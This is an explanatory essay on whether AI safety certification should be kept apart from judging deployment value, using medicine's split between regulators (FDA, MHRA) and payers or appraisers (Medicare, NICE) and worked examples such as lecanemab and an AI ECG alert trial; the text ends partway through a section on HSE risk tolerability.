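# Should certifying an AI system as safe be kept separate from judging whether it is worth deploying?

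## The two questions medicine asks of a new product

Safety certification is an official or independent finding that a product's risks lie within a set limit, and permission to sell or release the product depends on that finding. Value appraisal is a judgement of whether a product is worth using, given its effects, its cost and the alternatives. Medicine usually gives the two jobs to different bodies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug or medical device, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, decides whether to pay for it. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses drugs, and in England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether the National Health Service (NHS) should use them. The FDA weighs a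 limited kind of benefit as well as safety, which matters in deciding whether oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) should follow the same pattern.

Both decisions affect whether a new product reaches patients. The developer tests it, in the laboratory and often in people, and sends the results to a regulator. If the results are good enough, the regulator grants marketing authorisation, which is permission to sell; most devices that the FDA reviews get a lighter form of it, called "clearance". Doctors may then use the product and patients may buy it. Few patients can pay for an expensive treatment themselves, so the number who get it depends largely on the coverage decision, in which a payer decides whether, for whom and on what terms it will pay. Without coverage, a treatment that is legal to sell can be almost unobtainable. Many payers draw on health technology assessment (HTA), the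 systematic comparison of a health product with existing care.

### One drug, four concepts

Lecanemab, an antibody for people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, has been through both decisions in two countries. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in plaques in their brains. Eisai developed the drug with Biogen and sells it as Leqembi.

Safety concerns the harm a product may do. Lecanemab's common side effects, according to AJMC's *FDA Grants Full Approval for Alzheimer Drug Lecanemab*, are headache, reactions to the infusion and a group of abnormalities seen on brain scans. These abnormalities infrequently include life-threatening brain swelling, and the drug carries the FDA's boxed warning about them. The FDA accepted this known danger because it judged that the drug did enough good to justify it, so "safe" cannot mean harmless here. That judgement required weighing the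 drug's benefits as well as its harms.

Efficacy is whether a product works in a trial. Lecanemab's main trial enrolled 1,795 patients, as BioPharm International's *FDA Converts Eisai Alzheimer's Treatment to Traditional Approval* (2023) reports. The trial randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor investigators knew who was receiving which. After 18 months, the patients on lecanemab had declined 27% less than the others on a standard dementia rating scale, according to a statement from the two companies in Bio.News' *FDA grants traditional approval to LEQEMBI*. Both groups got worse, and the 27% is relative to the placebo group's decline.

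The FDA had first granted the drug "accelerated" approval in January 2023, on the weaker evidence that it reduced amyloid. Amyloid is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome people care about, in this case memory and the ability to cope with daily life. In July 2023 the FDA converted this to a traditional approval after determining that the larger trial verified a clinical benefit.

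Effectiveness is whether the product works in practice, where patients are frailer and more varied than trial volunteers and clinics are less well equipped. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, put this question directly to the makers of such antibodies. Under CMS's *Medicare Coverage Policy for Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid* (2022), studies of any drug in the class that had shown a direct clinical benefit had to find out whether it meaningfully slowed decline "in broad community practice". They also had to find out whether benefits and harms varied with the patient, the clinician and the setting, and how they changed over time. A trial can succeed and leave all of this open. (American device law uses the word "effectiveness" for what a maker must show before sale, which is usually closer to efficacy in the sense used here.)

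A judgment of value considers all of the above, plus the price and the alternatives. The MHRA licensed lecanemab in 2024, and NICE immediately published its first draft guidance, which found the drug too expensive. Pharmaphorum's *Dismay but little surprise as NICE rejects Alzheimer's drugs* estimates the price at around £20,000 a year before a confidential discount. NICE's final draft, *Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025), called the benefit relatively small and the cost of providing the drug high, since patients need an infusion in hospital every two weeks and intensive monitoring for side effects. NICE added that paying for lecanemab and a similar drug, donanemab, could displace other services that significantly benefit patients. This reasoning doesn't contradict the MHRA's decision, since the MHRA had no reason to consider how else the NHS might spend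 the money.

More than two years after the drugs were licensed, the question of their worth remains unsettled. Appeal panels upheld several of the manufacturers' objections to NICE's original decision, and in March 2026 NICE agreed to look at both drugs again (Alzheimer Europe, *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals*, 2026). By July its committees had met for a fourth time and the companies were in talks with NICE about access (Marshall, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*, 2026). In November the NHS still did not routinely fund either drug outside trials, according to BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*, a digest of a report in The Telegraph.

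### What the regulator tests

Until 1962, American law required drug manufacturers to prove only that their products were safe. That year, Congress added a requirement for "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. In practice, this typically means large randomised trials whose main measure of success the company has fixed beforehand (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). The requirement is demanding, but it generally covers only the claimed effect. A company can often win approval by showing that its drug beats a placebo, even where doctors already have a good drug for the same condition. When a trial compares the new drug with an existing one, it may be enough to show that the new drug is not much worse.

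Medical devices range from bandages to heart valves, and the FDA sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. It generally exempts the lowest-risk devices from review before sale. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the three main routes to market for the rest.

Premarket approval, the most rigorous of the three, is for high-risk devices, such as those that sustain life. The maker must demonstrate the device's safety and effectiveness without relying on the record of an earlier product.

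The 510(k) route is for devices of low to moderate risk that resemble something already on the market. The maker must show "substantial equivalence" to that earlier device, called the predicate. Submissions now average more than 1,000 pages and may include clinical data where the FDA thinks it appropriate, but the standard is that the new device be about as safe and effective as the predicate. Abulibdeh and colleagues object that gaps in evidence pass down a chain of predicates, so that a device is assumed to work although none of its predecessors was properly shown to. The FDA can break such a chain by barring a device from serving as a predicate, and it has barred 1,758 since 1976, most of them since 2012.

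It is harder to say how much harm gets through. By the FDA's count, fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year undergo a recall in its two more serious classes. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, note that 510(k) devices are nevertheless the most recalled of all, and that a maker may even use a recalled device as a predicate. 510(k) devices can have a low recall rate and still account for most recalls because most devices take that route. Recalls are evidence about malfunction and danger, so a device that works as designed but helps nobody would not normally prompt one.

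De Novo classification is the route for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. The Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) requires the applicant to describe the benefits and risks of using the device and provide data on its performance. The FDA then writes "special controls", conditions that devices of the new type must meet. Hillis and colleagues give the example of Viz.ai, a company whose software looks for signs of a blocked large artery in the brains of people who may be having a stroke and alerts the medical team. The FDA granted its De Novo request in February 2018. One special control required a demonstration of how the device would provide effective triage, meaning how it would get urgent cases seen first. By July 2022, another 30 devices in the same product category had gone through the lighter 510(k) route, so what the FDA accepted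 as a benefit in 2018 also set the standard for those devices.

For a related category of software that moves suspicious scans up the queue, the FDA requires a score above 0.95 on a measure of how well the software separates positive cases from negative ones, where 1 is perfect. The FDA is again using a surrogate endpoint, in this case accuracy, as the benefit. It is reasonable to expect quicker alerts to lead to quicker treatment and less disability, but the score doesn't measure either outcome.

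The European Union's equivalent for devices is CE marking. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply to one of about 40 "notified bodies", organisations that national authorities designate to assess devices. A successful application lets them sell the device throughout the EU. There is no predicate route and no fixed minimum score; the performance a manufacturer must show depends on what it claims for the device. Hillis and colleagues report that neither jurisdiction considers cost-effectiveness when clearing a device.

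Regulators assess benefit as well as safety, so calling their decision "safety" and the payer's decision "benefit" would misdescribe medicine. Regulators usually don't assess whether the product is better than the care patients already get, or whether the improvement is worth the money. Even the 510(k) route, which is entirely comparative, compares the product with an older device of the same kind, and only to check that it is no worse.

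### What the payer tests

Medicare may pay for something only if it falls within a benefit category that Congress has established, the law does not specifically exclude it, and it is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury (CMS, *Medicare Coverage of Items and Services*). CMS sometimes decides this for the whole country, but more often the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims decide, either through a local policy or one claim at a time. CMS has read "reasonable and necessary" to mean safe and effective, not experimental, and appropriate for Medicare beneficiaries, according to Duke-Margolis (2022), a health policy centre at Duke University.

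The first item on that list repeats the FDA's question. CMS nevertheless insists that the two standards differ, as it did in its *Response to Alzheimer’s Association’s Request to Reconsider the Final National Coverage Determination* (2023), when it refused to loosen its terms for drugs like lecanemab. Much of the difference is in which patients the evidence covers. About half of Medicare's beneficiaries have two or more diseases, and the trials that satisfy the FDA may include few such people (Franco, *RAPID Coverage Pathway Comments Due October 10, 2026*, 2026). A drug that helps a fit 62-year-old with one illness may be less effective and more harmful in a frail 80-year-old with three.

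Medicare's handling of the Alzheimer's drugs shows how a payer can build on a regulator's finding without adopting it wholesale. If the FDA had approved an antibody on amyloid reduction alone, Medicare would pay only for patients in a randomised trial, but once the FDA had seen a direct clinical benefit, it would pay for patients in looser studies, including registries that record what happens in ordinary care. Lecanemab moved from the first group to the second on 6 July 2023, and CMS announced a national registry the same day. This arrangement, called "coverage with evidence development", lets a payer cover a drug provisionally while collecting the missing data.

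Medicare and NICE treat cost differently. Chiquita Brooks-LaSure, then head of CMS, said the 2022 decision was made "without regard to cost", according to HealthPayerIntelligence's *CMS Releases Alzheimer’s Treatment National Coverage Determination*. For NICE, cost can be decisive even when the benefit is large. In December 2025 the MHRA approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection with close to 100% efficacy. In September 2026 NICE declined to recommend it for the NHS. Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, attributes the refusal to the price, which worked out at more than roughly £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, a unit equal to one year of life in full health. Collins writes for a patient advocacy group and thinks the refusal was wrong, but the role of price is clear. A large enough price cut would make the injection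 good value without any change in its trial results.

A coverage decision also binds only the payer that makes it. Medicare restricted Aduhelm, an earlier antibody of the same class, to patients in trials. At the same time, the state Medicaid programmes for people on low incomes had to cover it for those not also on Medicare, because its maker had signed a rebate agreement with the federal government. How far Medicare may limit payment for FDA-approved products is also legally disputed, and Daval and Kesselheim (2023) aim to clarify this in *Authority of Medicare to Limit Coverage of FDA-Approved Products*.

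The same trial can supply evidence for both judgements. National Medicare coverage decisions generally take nine to twelve months, and makers have often finished their trials for the FDA before learning what other evidence Medicare wanted. In August 2026, CMS's *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* proposed that, for certain innovative devices, CMS staff join the FDA and the manufacturer before the main trial begins to agree on the outcomes that matter to Medicare patients. If the device delivered those outcomes, CMS would publish a proposed coverage decision on the day of FDA authorisation. The legal standard for coverage would not change. It is uncertain whether many makers will take part. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, notes that an older scheme for reviewing evidence in parallel lists only two devices as having completed it.

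### The same two questions for AI

Some AI products are medical devices and already go through these decisions. For the rest, the question is whether the body that certifies an AI system as safe should also judge whether it is worth deploying. Policymakers could keep the two judgements apart, as medicine mostly does, have a single body weigh risk against benefit, require proof of benefit before sale, or certify safety and let buyers judge worth. The FDA considers benefit substantially before a product goes on sale, so medicine's example supports keeping the judgements apart less clearly than it might seem to.

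Anyone judging an AI product must first decide whether to assess the model or the system. An AI model is the trained software that turns an input, such as a scan or a question, into an output. An AI system is a product built around one or more models, with an interface, settings and limits on what it may do, and someone deploys it for a stated use. Two systems can share a model. Hillis and colleagues describe chest X-ray software from the company Annalise.ai that detects 124 kinds of finding in its European version, while the FDA had cleared the same algorithm for five. The European product could also mark where a finding lay on the image, but the American one could only flag its presence. Although both products use the same model, a radiologist might find one useful and the other a nuisance.

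Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, argue that an evaluation of health AI has to include the people and organisations around it, because an accurate output achieves nothing until somebody acts on it. Appraising value therefore means judging a system in use, with particular users and against a particular alternative. Safety certification can also apply to a system, but some dangers, such as an ability to help make weapons, come from the model itself and are present in every product that uses it.

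Both of medicine's decisions depend on a product's stated use. The FDA approves a drug for named conditions, and Medicare's proposed device pathway would cover a device only for the uses the FDA had authorised. A general-purpose language model has no such list of uses. A clinic might use the same model to draft letters and to advise patients on doses, and evidence that it saved time on the letters would be almost no help in judging its advice on doses.

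## How health technology assessment judges worth

Health technology assessment (HTA) judges a product for a particular use. An HTA body first specifies which patients would receive the product, what care they would otherwise get and which results would count as a benefit. Its analysts then search for evidence and estimate how much the product would add to patients' health and to costs, and a committee decides whether the health gain justifies the cost. Methods differ between countries, but NICE's are a good example because it publishes them in detail and applies them to digital products as well as drugs.

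### Fixing the question

NICE calls the written question a "scope". Under its manual (NICE, 2022; last revised in March 2026), a scope defines the population, the intervention (the product under assessment), the comparators and the outcomes.

Suppose a company offers AI software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. The comparator might be one radiologist reading alone or two reading independently. The software may catch cancers that a lone radiologist would miss but almost none that two would miss, even though its price and accuracy are the same in both cases. The population matters too, because lung cancer is far more common among heavy smokers with a persistent cough than among people having a routine X-ray before an operation.

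NICE compares a new treatment with established NHS practice, even when that practice includes a drug that no regulator has approved for those patients. It doesn't use products that the NHS funds only provisionally as comparators. Improving on established practice is often harder than satisfying the regulator.

The outcomes should matter to patients and their carers. They can include the effects of information that changes no treatment, because a diagnosis may relieve or cause anxiety and lets people plan. They can also include avoided harm, since a test that reveals an untreatable disease may spare the patient a pointless operation. NICE normally counts only costs and savings to the NHS and publicly funded social care, so it leaves out a patient's lost wages.

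Companies, clinicians and patient groups comment on a draft scope, normally for 28 days. This stage matters to them because a favourable comparator can largely decide an appraisal before anyone examines the trials.

### Searching for evidence and grading it

Someone who already favours a product can usually find a study to support it. NICE therefore asks for a systematic review. The reviewers set out in advance what they will search for and which studies they will accept. More than one reviewer should check each record, and they log the studies they reject. They also look for unpublished trials, since disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal.

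An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how reliably they can show that a product caused an effect. In the usual version, randomised trials come first, then studies that compare groups without randomising them, then reports on a series of patients with no comparison group, and finally expert opinion.

This order exists because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the product. Suppose hospitals that buy an AI alert have lower death rates than hospitals that don't. The alert may be saving lives, or the hospitals that can afford it may also be better staffed. Researchers call this confounding, and they can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as the number of nurses. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the product, so the groups start out different only by chance, even in characteristics nobody recorded.

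NICE has a "strong preference" for randomised trials when it estimates how much better one treatment is than another, but it recognises that a trial may end long before the disease does, enrol patients unlike those in ordinary clinics, or be unethical to run. With medical devices, staff may still be learning to use the product when the trial ends. Other studies help to fill these gaps.

Ranking evidence by study design alone is crude, because a careless trial can be less trustworthy than a careful observational study. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which many guideline panels and HTA bodies use, treats the design as a starting point. Reviewers rate their certainty in the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence normally starts at low.

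Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

- risk of bias: the studies have flaws in their design or conduct;
- inconsistency: their results disagree without a good explanation;
- indirectness: the patients, product, comparator or outcome differ from the ones in question;
- imprecision: the studies are too small to rule out a very different answer;
- publication bias: unfavourable results have probably stayed unpublished.

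A GRADE panel lowers its certainty rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. It can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses produce larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. A surrogate endpoint usually counts as indirect evidence. Even if researchers had shown convincingly that lecanemab clears amyloid, a panel would be less certain that it preserves memory.

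### Why accuracy is weak evidence of benefit

An accuracy study compares a test's results with those of a more trusted method to measure how often the test is right. Choi, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, reviewed AI that looks for poor blood supply to the heart and found that most of the evidence came from accuracy studies, much of it from old records at a single hospital. They separate five levels of evaluation: accuracy; accuracy compared with the clinicians or criteria that the software would assist or replace; effects on workflow, such as time to treatment; effects on patients, such as survival; and cost-effectiveness.

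An accurate result helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it and the treatment works. False alarms can make clinicians less likely to act. Suppose software correctly identifies 90% of people with a disease and 90% of people without it. Among 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the disease, it would find nine of the 10 but raise false alarms for 99 of the other 990. Only nine of its 108 alerts would be right, and doctors who notice this may stop paying attention to them.

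Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next, and a product can fail at one level but pass at a later one. Choi and colleagues describe a trial of AI-assisted reading of stress echocardiograms, ultrasound scans that show how the heart copes with exertion. The researchers could not show that assisted reading was at least about as good as ordinary reading at sending the right patients for further investigation, and it made no difference to patients' QALYs. In their economic analysis, they still judged the software plausibly cost-effective, depending on its price and on savings in clinicians' time estimated outside the trial.

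For diagnostic products, NICE prefers "end-to-end" studies, which follow patients from the test through treatment to the outcome. Where there are too few, it accepts linked evidence, in which analysts combine estimates of how many extra cases the test would find, how many of those patients would get treatment, and how much the treatment would help them. The third estimate is usually the least reliable because it comes from trials in patients diagnosed by older methods. Patients whose disease only the AI can detect may have milder cases and may benefit less from treatment.

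### From health effects to cost per QALY

An HTA body needs a common unit of benefit to compare a cancer drug with a hearing aid, and NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). According to NICE's answers to questions about its threshold, patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers convert the answers into a single number using surveys in which members of the public judged how good or bad different states of health would be. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0, so a year at 0.7 is worth 0.7 QALYs.

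Suppose patients on existing care live for four years at 0.6, which is 2.4 QALYs, and patients on a new product live for five years at 0.7, which is 3.5. The product adds 1.1 QALYs. If it also adds £22,000 to the cost of care, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) follows from this formula:

ICER = (cost of new product − cost of comparator) ÷ (QALYs with new product − QALYs with comparator)

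Here the ratio is £22,000 ÷ 1.1, or £20,000 per QALY. Whether that is good value depends on what else the money could buy. If the NHS could buy a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, the same £22,000 would buy 0.88 QALYs there, 0.22 fewer than the new product provides. Economists call this difference the net health benefit.

Trials rarely last long enough to supply all these numbers, so analysts build a model. A common type moves imaginary patients between states such as "well", "ill" and "dead", year by year, with probabilities from trials and other studies. Analysts give less weight to costs and benefits further in the future, and rerun the model with different assumptions to see whether the result holds. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model based on a trial of AI that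 screens for weak pumping of the heart. According to Mayo Clinic, whose researchers worked on the study, screening cost $27,858 per QALY overall and $1,651 in outpatient settings. Such figures depend partly on what happens to patients after a trial ends, which a model can only estimate.

By the same calculation, a product that is slightly worse than existing care can still be cost-effective. If replacing a specialist's reading with AI software saved £500 per patient but lost 0.01 QALYs, it would save £50,000 for every QALY lost. NICE judges such products against its usual cost-effectiveness range, so a committee could accept the trade. A medical device that performed worse than its predicate could fail the FDA's 510(k) test regardless of how much money it saved.

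### The committee's decision

NICE's independent committees compare the ICER with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, which replaced £20,000 to £30,000 in 2026. Below £25,000, a committee normally recommends the product, and if it doesn't, it has to explain its doubts about the model or the certainty of the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must refer explicitly to the certainty of the estimate, benefits the QALY doesn't capture and health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case has to be even stronger. For certain treatments for ultra-rare diseases, the range starts at £100,000.

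No government had changed the core threshold in the 26 years since NICE was created. NICE already recommended 91% of the treatments it evaluated, and it expects the higher threshold to add only three to five medicines a year. The UK government's consultation document, *Changes to NICE regulations*, also set out a plan to give ministers a limited power to set the core threshold, while keeping the existing ban on ministers directing the substance of NICE's guidance. Under this arrangement, elected politicians decide roughly how much the NHS should pay for a QALY, and NICE's committees decide whether a given product delivers one at that price.

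A committee has several options besides yes and no.

| Recommendation | When a committee may choose it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The evidence supports both benefit and value for money | The NHS must fund the product, normally within three months |
| Use in specific circumstances | The case holds only for some patients or settings | The NHS must fund it for those |
| Managed access (medicines only) | The medicine could plausibly be cost-effective, and data from the next five years could settle the matter | A dedicated fund pays temporarily while the data come in |
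| Use while generating evidence (devices, diagnostics and digital products only) | In exceptional cases, where the potential benefit is significant but the evidence is missing or uncertain | Hospitals may use the product, but the NHS has no duty to fund it |
| Research only | More research is needed first | The NHS has no duty to fund it |
| No use | The evidence doesn't support the product, and more evidence probably wouldn't help | The NHS should not use it |

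The maker of promising AI software has to find hospitals willing to pay for it themselves, without the temporary funding that a promising medicine can get while its maker gathers data. Companies and other formal participants can appeal against the final draft of an appraisal, as lecanemab's makers did.

### An AI alert in Taiwanese hospitals

Few AI products have enough evidence for a full assessment. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) counted 19 published economic evaluations of AI in health care, compared with 1,614 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by September 2026. One product with unusually good evidence is an alert tested in Taiwan and described in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024).

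The software estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. In the intervention group, doctors received an AI report, with a warning if the patient's score was above the 95th percentile of a wider population. About a tenth of the hospital patients scored that high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group.

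The difference is 0.7 percentage points, or seven deaths per 1,000 patients. Dividing 1 by 0.007 gives 143, so doctors would have to use the system for about 143 patients to avert one death. Choi and colleagues report the result of an economic analysis of the trial: an extra cost of $59,500 per death averted. Spread over 143 patients, that is about $416 each. The ratio has the same form as an ICER per QALY, with deaths averted in the denominator:

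$416 extra per patient ÷ 0.007 deaths averted per patient ≈ $59,500 per death averted

These calculations use rounded death rates, so the cost per patient is approximate. That cost probably covers more than the software, since high-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care.

The cost per death averted is very uncertain. Lin and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that patients in the intervention group died at a rate 17% lower than the others. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true reduction could be as much as 30% or as little as 1%. If the cost per patient stayed at $416, the intervention would cost about $32,000 per death averted with a 30% reduction and nearly $1 million with a 1% reduction.

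The published interval for the cost per death averted is less extreme than this rough calculation but still very wide, from −$4,657 to $385,950. At the negative end, the alert would avert deaths and save money. There is no accepted threshold for a death averted, so the economic analysts derived a range of $232,638 to $398,808 from what Taiwan is willing to pay per QALY. The central estimate of $59,500 is well below that range. However, the probability that the alert was cost-effective reached 95% only at a threshold of $409,321, just above the range.

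A committee that went by the best estimate would therefore approve the alert easily, while one that insisted on 95% certainty would narrowly refuse it. NICE is closer to the first, since it starts from the most plausible ICER and treats uncertainty as one consideration among several. That seems the better approach here, because a hospital can switch the software off if later results are disappointing, and refusing it would probably forgo a real benefit.

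An HTA body would still want to know how long the survivors lived. The cost would be $11,900 per QALY if each death averted added five QALYs, but $119,000 if it added half a QALY. Many patients whose ECGs indicated high risk were seriously ill with cancer or infection, so some of those saved may have died soon after day 90.

Under GRADE, this evidence would start at high certainty because the trial was randomised. A panel might lower it one level for imprecision, since the interval for the hazard ratio nearly reaches 1, the value for no effect. An English panel might lower it another level for indirectness, because Taiwanese hospitals have different staffing and routines. Several of the researchers could gain financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the algorithm, which makes an independent repeat of the trial more valuable. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence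 for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of a different ECG alert, designed to detect weak pumping of the heart. It found no difference in deaths, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 and an interval from 0.84 to 1.17. The two alerts looked for different things, so this result doesn't refute the first, but it is a reason not to assume that ECG alerts in general save lives.

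### Objections to the QALY

Converting deaths averted into QALYs would make the alert's worth depend on how healthy the survivors were, and many people object to this. A treatment that gives a year of life to people in full health counts as 1 QALY per patient, while one that gives a year to people whose health is rated 0.6 because of a permanent disability counts as 0.6. The philosopher John Harris argued in 1987 that this is a double injustice, because people who already have the misfortune of poor health then get lower priority for treatment that would save their lives. In 2010 the United States Congress barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage.

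Defenders reply that HTA bodies compare products rather than choosing between individual patients. They add that the same low scores give a large credit to any treatment that relieves a disability. The second reply is sound, but it doesn't help people who want to live longer with a disability that no treatment can change. Some assessors therefore publish a second figure that counts every added year of life equally. But on that measure, a drug that gives patients an extra year in good health scores no better than one that gives them an extra year in pain.

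Critics also object to whose opinions set the scores. NICE uses those of the general public, who have to imagine most of the conditions. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders do. Using patients' own ratings would place more value on prolonging their lives but less on curing them, because someone who already rates life at 0.8 has only 0.2 to gain.

Others object that adding up QALYs ignores who receives them. A hundredth of a QALY for each of 1,000 people counts the same as 10 QALYs for one person who would otherwise die. NICE partly addresses this by giving extra weight to the most severe diseases and allowing up to ten times the normal price per QALY for ultra-rare ones. Many people consider these adjustments fairer, but they mean NICE gets less total health for its money.

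Economists also worry that the threshold is too high. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS's existing spending produced an extra QALY for about £13,000. If that is still roughly right, paying £25,000 for a QALY from a new drug takes nearly two QALYs from other patients, whom nobody can identify. The estimate is uncertain and used data from before 2010. But the government's reason for raising the threshold, to improve access to new medicines, doesn't address the loss to other patients.

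### Shared science and national verdicts in the EU

People who agree on how well a drug works can still disagree about its worth, and the EU's system separates the two questions. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021), national HTA bodies work together on a "joint clinical assessment", which compares a product's effectiveness and safety with those of existing alternatives. The report describes the size of the effects and how certain they are, but it may not contain "any value judgement or conclusions on the overall clinical added value". Each country considers cost, ethics and the organisation of care itself, and decides whether the product is worth using, what to pay and whether to reimburse it. According to a European Parliament summary, countries must give the joint report "due consideration" and attach it to their own assessments.

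The separation is less clean than the wording suggests, because choosing which populations, comparators and outcomes to assess already involves a view of what matters. The regulation deals with this by requiring the scope to cover what all the member states need. Countries where doctors use different older drugs can each find their own comparison in the report, but this makes the report longer and gives the manufacturer more work.

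Joint assessment began in January 2025 with new cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. It extends to drugs for rare diseases in 2028 and to other new medicines in 2030. The first joint assessment covered tovorafenib, a drug for a type of brain tumour in children, according to IQWiG's *A significant step in the new EU HTA process* (2026). IQWiG, a German HTA institute, prepared it with Irish colleagues, and a separate German committee will use it to judge the drug's benefit for German patients. *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026) reports that by late June 2026, national bodies had started 18 joint assessments, published one and discontinued three. Two more reports had appeared by mid-July. Three reports are too few to tell whether countries will rely on the shared science or redo it.

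The regulation lists AI software among the criteria for selecting medical devices for joint assessment, but few AI products are likely to qualify. A device must first belong to one of the higher risk classes and have gone through a special consultation with expert panels, which mainly covers implants and devices that deliver drugs. Software that reads scans would normally not qualify, however many patients it affected.

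### Evidence standards for digital products

A full NICE appraisal is slow and expensive, and a hospital may want to buy dozens of apps and programs that will never go through one. For these, NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) sets out what evidence a developer should be able to show. It sorts products into tiers by what they do. In the first version, the lowest tier covered software that helps a health service run but has no direct effect on patients' health, and the highest included software that diagnoses or treats.

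Covington's *NICE adopts evidence standards for the development and assessment of digital health* (2018) describes a framework whose lowest tier required only a plausible account of how the product would work, which experts in the field considered useful and relevant. In the highest tier, best practice was a high-quality randomised trial in a setting relevant to the UK, against a relevant comparator, showing consistent benefits that included clinical outcomes. Each tier also had a minimum standard below best practice, so even a diagnostic product could satisfy the framework without such a trial.

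NICE revised the framework in 2022 to align it more closely with the regulators' rules and to include algorithms that keep changing after release, which the first version had left out. The tiers are now A, B and C, with C the most demanding. Most digital therapies fall into C, according to *Phase 3 evaluation and guidance* from NIHR Maudsley BRC, a London mental health research centre. The tiers are separate from the MHRA's risk classes for medical devices, but NICE designed them to correspond.

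NICE therefore asks for more proof of benefit where a product could do more harm, even though it is judging value and the MHRA is responsible for safety. This is sensible for clinical evidence, because a useless diagnostic tool can delay treatment, while a useless appointment system mostly wastes money. The waste can still be large, and in the 2018 version NICE set the requirements for economic evidence separately, according to how much money a buyer would commit. A hospital group about to spend millions on scheduling software would need little clinical evidence but a thorough costing.

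## The case for keeping the two judgements apart

Some regulators decide whether an activity is safe enough without deciding whether it is worthwhile. Britain's nuclear inspectors, for example, license a power station without judging whether the country needs its electricity. Arguments for treating AI the same way are based on the different evidence each judgement needs, differences between places, fairness to the people who bear the risk, and the regulator's independence. The arguments from fairness and independence are the strongest, and other industries have decades of experience with both.

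### Evidence and place

The two judgements require different expertise. Certifying safety means working out how a product can fail, how often and how badly, which takes engineers, security testers and specialists in the particular hazard. Judging value takes economists, trial researchers and people who know the job the product would change. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services made a version of this argument about Alzheimer's drugs. But a single body could employ both kinds of staff, so the argument supports separate teams more than separate institutions.

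A single body making both judgements would find it harder to deal with differences between places. Software that leaks patients' records is dangerous in any hospital, but whether a system is worth deploying depends on local prices and alternatives, such as how many radiologists already read each X-ray. European legislators allowed for this by letting a device with a CE mark be sold throughout the EU while leaving each country to decide whether to pay for it. A certifier that also judged worth would have to reach a separate finding for each kind of buyer, or impose one buyer's answer on the rest.

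With AI, however, safety also depends on the setting. In September 2026 a commission set up by the MHRA published its report on regulating AI in health care. A response from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), argues that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough, because hospitals must also ask whether their own staff are using it safely. A doctor may be nominally responsible for a decision that the software has in practice made. A certifier can require a doctor to review every result, but someone at the hospital has to find out whether tired staff on a night shift do so. The same people could also judge whether the software is worth having, in which case the buyer would be responsible for both that judgement and some of the safety work.

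### Risks to people who don't benefit

A patient who takes lecanemab risks brain swelling but may keep their memory for longer. The FDA can weigh the risk against the benefit because both fall on the same person, who is free to refuse the drug. People who live beside a chemical works bear the risk of an explosion, while most of the benefit goes to its owners and customers. If a regulator compared only the total risk with the total benefit, a large enough benefit to customers could justify almost any danger to the neighbours.

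The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, developed an answer to this problem for nuclear power and then extended it to other industries. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which followed a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

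HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a later guide for all industries, divides risks into three regions. The table gives the suggested boundaries for a member of the public.

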